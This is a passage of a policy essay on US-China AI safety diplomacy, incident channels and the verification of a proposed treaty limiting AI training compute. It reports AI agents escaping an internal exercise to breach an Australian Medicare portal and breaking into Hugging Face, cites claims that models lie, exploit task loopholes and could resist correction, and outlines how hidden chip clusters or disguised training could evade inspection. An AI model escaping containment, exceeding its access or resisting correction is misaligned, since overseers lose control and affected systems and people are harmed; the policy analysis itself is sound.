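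The Chinese officials who speak to foreigners may have the least control over the rest of the government. Asia Society judges that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI, while more powerful bodies such as the state planning commission can overrule the Ministry of Commerce. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, ranks above the internet regulator in the party hierarchy and could get a warning to the top leadership quickly. Brookings mentions a rumour that China might send Cai to the first meeting, but warns that this would help only if both sides also brought people who understood the models.

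Brookings blames the trouble in Geneva on a mismatch between the two delegations, but Asia Society says both governments sent generalists. The known leaders of the American team fit Asia Society's account better, though they may have brought specialists with them. On either account, no delegate could both explain a model test and commit a government to act on it.

Agreements achieve little because governments lack the institutions to implement them, but governments can hire testers, name a responsible office and give it access to the leadership. A treaty would need the same institutions and more of them. Still, a modest agreement will not necessarily be easy to carry out.

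### Would the Medicare breach have triggered the channel?

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 illustrates the problem better. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). On 24 September, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised the delay. The incident channel did not yet exist, but suppose it had been open since the spring.

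The US government would first have had to know about the breach, and only OpenAI could have told it early. The June executive order would not have helped much, because it invites companies to submit finished models for testing shortly before release, and this was a research model in an internal exercise. CAISI has regular contact with OpenAI, so the company could have called, but only if it had noticed the breach, understood it and chosen to report it.

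Officials would then have had to decide whether the event qualified. No threshold has been published, so the closest thing to a usable test is an outside definition. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The event certainly involved unexpected behaviour, but it would not have qualified under this definition because protecting a table of health statistics did not require an emergency response.

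Whether to warn Beijing might have been less clear at the time. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised. An official who heard that an American AI agent had perhaps entered four government systems, and did not yet know what it had taken, could reasonably have argued for a warning. Bessent would have needed opinions from the agencies best placed to judge each question: CAISI on the model's behaviour, the NSA on the intrusion, and the State Department on the diplomatic damage. Because Australia is a close American ally, Washington could hardly have told Beijing about a vulnerability in an Australian government network before telling Canberra, and it might not have wanted to tell Beijing at all.

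Finally, the call would have required someone to place it and someone in Beijing who could understand it. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI could handle such calls for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry and CAC for China. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing has let military contacts lapse when relations were bad. The existing Defense Telephone Link would have been little use anyway, since it needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

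So the channel would almost certainly have gone unused, and by most definitions that would have been correct. The standing body that Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would suit this kind of accident better. Modelled on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea, it would set up emergency notices, agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. In a review of the Medicare breach, American officials could have described how an agent got out of an exercise, and Chinese developers could have checked their own exercises for the same fault.

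Suppose the agent had entered a health portal in China. Chinese security officials who found an American system inside a government network would probably have suspected espionage. A channel could help a great deal here, because Chinese officials could call and ask. But if OpenAI had told the US government no sooner than it told the Australian government, American officials would have truthfully denied any knowledge of the agent for up to 84 days. Once the facts came out, Chinese officials would have had good reason to think the Americans had lied.

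The usefulness of a direct line between governments therefore depends on the reporting inside each country. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the absence of private companies was a key gap in the American proposal. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped on both sides, but they would open the channel anyway because building it will take time and a crisis may come first. That seems right, provided Washington also makes its companies report quickly. The Australian government would need to speed up too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in Canberra in officials' emails and texts.

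### Whether talks would help China catch up

American critics fear that China will use safety talks to collect technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the best account of this danger, although it favours engagement. Some safety methods directly make a model more useful. For example, training on human ratings teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, and the same method can make it loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are particularly valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

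RAND also points out that better brakes let people drive faster. Similarly, an army or a power company is more willing to use a more reliable model, and the extra use could cause more accidents than the added reliability prevents. If Chinese agencies adopted Sheehan's technique and had 25% fewer accidents per use, but used models 50% more, total accidents would rise by 12.5% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). With a 25% reduction per use, the technique lowers total accidents only if use grows by less than a third.

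One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A better reply is that talks are a minor source of leaks. Lim and Kok reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and that China rejected the accusation as groundless. If the accusation is true, distillation gives those companies much more American knowledge than a seminar on testing would.

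Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues the opposite, that the talks would inform Washington. She told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI, and that without it they could not understand China's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remark may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it may also lead Chinese officials to say as little as possible in the talks.

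RAND's own solution is to keep to less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and the capability thresholds that should cause alarm. Discussing these reveals little sensitive information, and China has practical experience to offer, since all three of the AI regulations it had by early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. But these subjects are of limited help with Sheehan's greatest worry, that even the best scientists do not know how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe. The critics therefore have a good case for caution over technical methods, but hardly any case against an incident channel, which requires no American engineering secrets.

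### Whether the measures are too weak

People who fear superintelligence object that limited cooperation does not affect the race. Harjani, who considers the notification system a useful step, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel might "prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

Parallel action is limited because each country takes only the precautions that it would want even if its rival took none. A government will gladly test a model for hidden faults, because it does not want its own systems to fail, but it will not accept a long delay that makes sense only if its rival delays too. Bessent gave an example of this reasoning on 8 September, in a remark that the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, has quoted: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Only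 a promise that each side could check would answer that objection. The think tank therefore wants not only an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems but also talks between the administration and Beijing on the pace of development.

Supporters reply that governments cannot begin with such a promise. In RAND's newsletter, researchers who studied the race to human-level AI write that cooperation will not arise on its own and that work on its foundations is urgent. RAND's commentary on AI security cites the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. Earlier contacts between experts had made that possible, and the lack of such contacts hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan. IFP would likewise use the present dialogue to prepare for verification later.

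That argument is convincing if there is enough time. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce working technical and political channels. If freely downloadable models remain no more than a year behind the best ones, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's most dangerous models before those channels are working.

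## The case for a binding treaty, and whether it could be checked

Supporters of a binding treaty think warning lines and shared tests would do little good once a company had built a superintelligence it could not control. They want both governments to stop well short of superintelligence and let each other check that they have stopped. Someone can agree with them about the danger and still doubt that inspectors could catch a government that cheated.

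### Why supporters want a verified limit

Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a network of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers have not yet solved much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks, or being talked out of their safeguards. The MIRI team conclude that someone will probably build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control one. Such a system could stop its makers from correcting their mistake and would endanger people in every country.

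If they are right, the other strategies offer little protection. An American lead would not protect Americans from an accident in their own country, and a warning over a hotline would come too late. One country also could not make itself safe by stopping alone. The MIRI team estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody else did, they would gain perhaps a couple of years.

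In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at or attended leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinions about something that has never happened, and most respondents gave lower odds. But the argument for a treaty does not depend on high odds. Governments regulate nuclear power strictly because of accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

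The case for a treaty depends on advanced AI being hard to control. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do most of the safety research, in which case a short pause, or none, might be enough. The MIRI team reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. This shows that the companies' plan could fail, though not that it will. A government that thinks the plan will probably work has much less reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

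Such a government might still sign, because a verified limit would also keep its rival from getting a superintelligence that did obey orders. Washington and Beijing could therefore support the same treaty without agreeing on which danger was greater.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The MIRI team wrote their proposal as a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

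The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the ceiling, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The MIRI team set the ceiling this low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

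To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare the site of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or move the cluster to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

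The draft also bans some research, although its writers admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Scientists could not look for ways to make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, or design more efficient AI chips. They could still work on narrow applications such as drug discovery. Without this ban, researchers could make more dangerous models while staying under the ceiling.

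A government that suspected cheating could ask for an explanation within five days and then for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the project, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do that.

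A more basic weakness of challenge inspections is that the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other governments could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. If Beijing refused, Washington would know that something was probably wrong, but not whether Beijing was hiding a forbidden training run or a secret it was entitled to keep.

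The team do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch six stages:

1. The two presidents declare some uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels, give notice of very large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems.
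3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on control, while governments prepare for the social effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but they have not announced the first-stage promise on cyberattacks or chip tracking. The team acknowledge that the full treaty would cost industry a great deal, sacrifice useful AI, risk leaking secrets and give up the American lead, and say neither government is yet worried enough to sign it.

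### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder system based on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. An International AI Agency would similarly encourage frontier AI, set safety standards for it and, in time, audit the largest data centers. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the new agency's standards.

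| Point | MIRI draft | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence | Let frontier training continue under safety rules |
| Leaders | The United States and China | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations | Extra scrutiny above about 10^26, a figure that would rise |
| Inspection | On site from the beginning | Remote checks first and site visits later |
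| Reward for joining | Continued use and purchase of AI chips | Access to the newest AI chips |

The chip agreement is plausible because few companies make the best chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. A country also could not rely on a stockpile for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Critics say AI is software and cannot be inspected like uranium, but Belfield answers that training it takes huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can detect.

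Speed is a bigger problem, since the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Belfield also expects American allies to leave China out because of the general rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. An agency without China might make American and European AI safer, but it could not tell the US what was happening in Chinese laboratories or reassure China about American ones.

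### How large a secret project would have to be

Whether inspectors could find a forbidden training run depends mainly on its size. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so in that time the chip performs

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, multiplying the number of chips by 1.4 gives the run's power use in kilowatts.

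| Size of the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24, the draft's ceiling | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^23, its limit on further training of existing models | 29 | 0.04 megawatts |

A project in the top row would use as much electricity as a small city. A government could spread the work over a year, but it would still need about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts. Either version would be very hard to hide from a rival's satellites. The second project would fit in an ordinary industrial building and use less power than many factories.

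Dangerous work is becoming possible with less computation. The MIRI team cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A secret project could also skip much of the work through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a larger one that someone else has already trained.

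The bottom row is a problem for the draft. Anyone can download many powerful models, and the MIRI team say it is feasible to prevent people from modifying them heavily. But by their figures, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so they would reach the draft's limit of 10^23 for such modifications in 73 days. The draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, so a government could break this rule many times over using clusters it had no duty to declare.

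A treaty would be easiest to check if governments signed it while dangerous models still needed enormous data centers. Supporters take this as a reason to hurry. A skeptic could reply that a treaty that gets harder to check every year is a poor basis for giving up a military advantage. The proposed ban on research is meant to address this objection by slowing advances that let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, but research is much harder to inspect than data centers.

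### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, watching known ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computation.

Tracking new chips is the most promising part of verification. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each chip as it is made. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers, especially since developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. But China is building its own supply chain, which it would also have to open to inspection.

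The chips already sold are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times the number in the top row of the table. Most of these chips are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, but nobody can yet show this. The MIRI team estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

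Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can help find big data centers because these need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the cooling towers that remove it look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, which is where the 4-megawatt project would fall. However, the test used few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

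Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. If a country admitted inspectors, they could visit every unexplained 10-megawatt user, but at 0.1 megawatts they would have to search among millions of ordinary businesses.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think a site of the larger size would be hard to hide. Some people have suggested that a state could hide its chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, noise or cameras would reveal such a site, which researchers had not seriously investigated before.

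### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately, with no new technology. It is harder to show that the chips are being used only to answer users' questions, not to train a forbidden model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a fairly simple way to prevent large training runs. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a trained model to answer questions mostly send out short pieces of text. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between each group and the rest. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. The method would work less well if researchers found ways to train over slow connections, which is one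 reason the MIRI draft would ban research into such techniques.

Inspectors could also check an operator's records. The operator would declare every job the chips had run, and inspectors would repeat a sample on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared jobs accounted for all the chips' time, the chips would have had no time for a secret run. No such jointly trusted computers exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way around part of this problem. A device on the cable between the data center and the outside world would turn all the traffic into short digital fingerprints, which inspectors could store without reading the traffic. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the data center had no second cable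 to the outside.

Power meters and other sensors could provide a separate check, because a chip's electricity use depends on what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that sorts jobs by such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when users were cooperative. A cheating government would disguise training as something else, such as weather simulation, and nobody has systematically tested the software against that.

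In principle, a chip's location could be roughly confirmed by how quickly it answered a coded signal, since the answer cannot travel faster than light. A chip could also count its own operations and stop at a limit. However, a government that extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else, and the counters on today's H100s were built to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began in early 2027, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, and think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

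Ansari finds that the devices a treaty needs most are generally the least developed, and suggests a more modest standard for them. The IAEA's seals and cameras cannot rule out cheating, but they make it likely to leave traces. This is a reasonable standard for uranium, because a country usually needs months or years to turn diverted material into a bomb. It is less reassuring for AI if the first serious violation could cause a catastrophe before other countries can respond.

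All these methods are meant to detect training. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought that existing models were not yet capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence just by running. That assumption is much weaker now that coding agents play the crucial role in AI engineering that Rendall and colleagues described. Inspectors might now need to know what permitted models are working on, in data centers that also serve millions of ordinary users.

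### Spies, informers and researchers

Human sources may reveal a secret training run that satellites miss, because it needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, the only layers that governments could use with little preparation. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that monitor data between the chips, and power sensors. A cheat would have to defeat every working layer, so several imperfect methods together could deter cheating better than any one alone.

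The MIRI draft would protect informers from punishment and offer them and their families asylum. These protections would probably work less well in China than in the United States. An American engineer can already report a violation to a newspaper or a senator, while a Chinese engineer at a military site would risk prison before reaching a foreign embassy. American negotiators would have to assume that informers would expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, and rely on intelligence gathering to detect the Chinese violations that informers missed.

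Checking the ban on research would depend almost entirely on monitoring people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism that might help. It gives some grounds for optimism, because few people can advance the frontier and they need chips to test their ideas. The MIRI team put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments could interview these people regularly and notice if many of them disappeared from public work at once. But the 2026 paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. A government breaking the ban would then have fewer researchers to hide, and other governments would learn little by interviewing the rest.

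### Military secrets and the temptation to cheat

American defence officials would object to Chinese inspectors in data centers that hold war plans. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that American drug companies later opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect trade secrets. The MIRI draft therefore allows more automatic monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would naturally do it at a military site. There would be many such sites if Secretary Hegseth carried out his plan to put AI into every part of the armed forces.

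Sealed power meters and fingerprints of network traffic would reveal less than an on-site inspection, so they are the best answer to the objection that checking a treaty would expose secrets. Until engineers have built them and each side's experts have tried to break them, the two governments must choose between exposing secrets and accepting gaps in what they can check.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general technology with countless uses, and that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. The first point is partly right. Inspectors can count chips, but the count is a weaker guide each year to what a country can do with them. The second depends on where the treaty sets its ceiling. A ceiling between the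 two countries' best models would let China catch up. The MIRI ceiling is below models that both countries already have, so China could not legally train a model to match the best American one.

The reward for cheating could be enormous. Suppose a government would gain G from a secret superintelligence and lose L if caught in time, and let p be the chance of being caught. Cheating pays if

(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L).

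If the gain from cheating is nine times the loss from being caught, inspectors would need a better than 90% chance of catching the project before it succeeded. No one can promise that for a 4-megawatt site. But the gain is large only if the government expects to control what it builds. If its leaders believe that a superintelligence would probably escape their control, the gain disappears and even weak inspections may be enough. The treaty would be safest between two governments that both feared the technology, though each would still have to be convinced that the other's fear was real.

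A government could also break the treaty openly. The chips would still exist, and by the MIRI team's figures, a country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. Other governments would have less than four months to respond, and their main options would be sanctions, which work slowly, or an attack on a nuclear power. The team accept this risk because destroying the chips would also end their harmless uses.

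### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if all 100 senators vote. In September 2026, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how to develop, test and use frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, and that all 17 were Democrats. Even if all 17 would vote for a strict treaty, it would need 50 more votes, including many from Republicans.

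A treaty has some support on the right. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to get a strong agreement from Xi because competition was making loss of control more likely. But one article is little evidence that 20 or more Republican senators would vote for a treaty against the wishes of a Republican president. Trump would have to want the treaty himself, in which case some senators who now oppose limits might follow him.

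Verification would matter a great deal in a Senate debate over an AI treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents said that the United States could not detect small secret tests. In 2010 it approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and provided for on-site inspections, by 71 to 26. Nuclear tests produce seismic waves and inspectors can count missiles, but supporters of an AI treaty would have to defend a verification system that has trouble finding a few thousand chips in an industrial building.

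A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missile launchers. Opponents could still filibuster it in the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes.

Congress would have to pass laws in any case, because private companies own most of the chips and do most of the training. Congress might also have to compensate companies whose chips the government moved. Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers have proposed the domestic half of such a system in a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By itself, the bill would bind only the United States, and most of its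 opponents would ask why China should be free to continue.

### Agreements that need fewer checks

Many useful agreements don't need inspectors, because neither side would lose much if the other cheated. Examples include a shared statement, a channel for reporting incidents and an exchange of testing methods. If Beijing failed to report an accident, Washington would be no worse off than if the channel had never existed, unless it had relaxed its own precautions.

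Advance notice of very large training runs would need only light checking, because each government already watches the other's biggest data centers from space and could ask about any not mentioned in a notice. An agreement to test models before release would need more checking, because inspectors would have to know that the model a company tested was the one it later released. Scher and Thiergart think that protected areas inside modern chips could soon help to show this without exposing the model, although perhaps not securely enough to stop a determined government. They are less confident that the tests would measure the right dangers.

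The two governments could also start with a much higher ceiling. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Satellites and factory records would probably reveal a violation that large, even with few foreign inspectors in either country. At the present rate of progress, though, a ceiling of 10^27 would within two years permit models that take about 10^28 operations to train today. To keep the ceiling equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to a third of its level every year, and in about four years they would again have to look for 4-megawatt buildings.

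## What Beijing wants and what it fears

A cap on AI training would not work without China, and Chinese leaders have not publicly proposed one. They say that AI must stay under human control. They also want to help write the rules, and they want Washington to stop citing security as a reason to restrict Chinese companies.

### Human control, and security as a pretext

Xi gave the official position at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'. Xi named no country, but the United States justifies its chip controls and trade blacklists as national security measures.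 He wants governments to guard against AI's dangers without using them as a reason to hold back a rival.

Xi asked for stability without slower progress, comparing AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also praised AI Plus, the state programme for spreading AI through the economy.

Translation hides part of the disagreement with Washington. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western safety groups, points out in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), an article from the state broadcaster CCTV on the "low-hanging fruit" of cooperation. The word also covers political order. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) notes that the AI Safety Governance Framework issued by China's internet regulator in September 2025 lists among the dangers of AI disinformation that could "threaten social stability"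 and the seizing of "discourse power" online. A Chinese official who agrees that AI must be safe may therefore partly mean that chatbots must not undermine the Party.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not intend and even threaten human survival.

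*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst". However, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, so the editors did not treat it as a slip.

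Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperating on flood forecasts might build some trust, but it would not help keep a frontier model under control. Qing Yuan blames the distrust on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form small clubs outside the UN, and says the distrust has blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. By that account, Washington has to change its conduct before the two sides can discuss the worst dangers.

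A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, signed Zhong Yan, took a similar line after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan treated loss of control as a real risk and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of losing control completely. The commentary blamed American policy for leaving AI to the market and called the incident proof of the consequences. But it also said that refusing to develop AI was "by no means" the answer, and criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly. Party writers can use a fear that may be sincere to criticise the United States.

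### The UN and the new organisation in Shanghai

Beijing prefers to make rules in bodies that Washington cannot dominate. On 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". None of the aims Xinhua reported involves inspections, model tests or limits on development.

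Xi's offers the next day were mostly about access. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Poorer governments have good reason to welcome these offers, which do not weaken China's position in its competition with the United States.

The argument behind them is about inequality. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and warns that other countries will have to adapt to rules they had no part in writing. China's own position is awkward because Beijing speaks for the countries left behind while its companies compete for the lead. Zhou Li, in a September essay on the global AI order, boasts that models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai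 are closing in on the best American ones.

Qing Yuan acknowledges that going through the UN is also difficult in practice, because negotiating a single technical standard can take years and the UN has struggled to coordinate the rest. Chinese scholars therefore see room for a bilateral track. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on principles first and then take them to the UN. He insists that this would not be a "G2" in which two countries run the world. Xiao notes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

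### What Beijing asks of its own companies

Domestic rules are better evidence of intent than speeches, because Chinese companies bear the cost. The security assessments that China requires for chatbots began largely as political control. Regulators' concern has since shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). A newer edition of the safety framework, which guides companies but is not binding, includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

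A binding AI law may follow. On 3 November 2026, the state planning commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The announcement is notable partly because the commission's main job is economic growth. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it, so a promise to legislate is weak evidence that a law is coming until a draft appears. The most informative part of a draft would be any duty to test for loss of control before release, because such a duty would do little for censorship and would slow developers down.

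According to Concordia, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety, however, rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

### Why safety talks can look like containment

Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In March, Xiao had written in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that many in China see "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of security.

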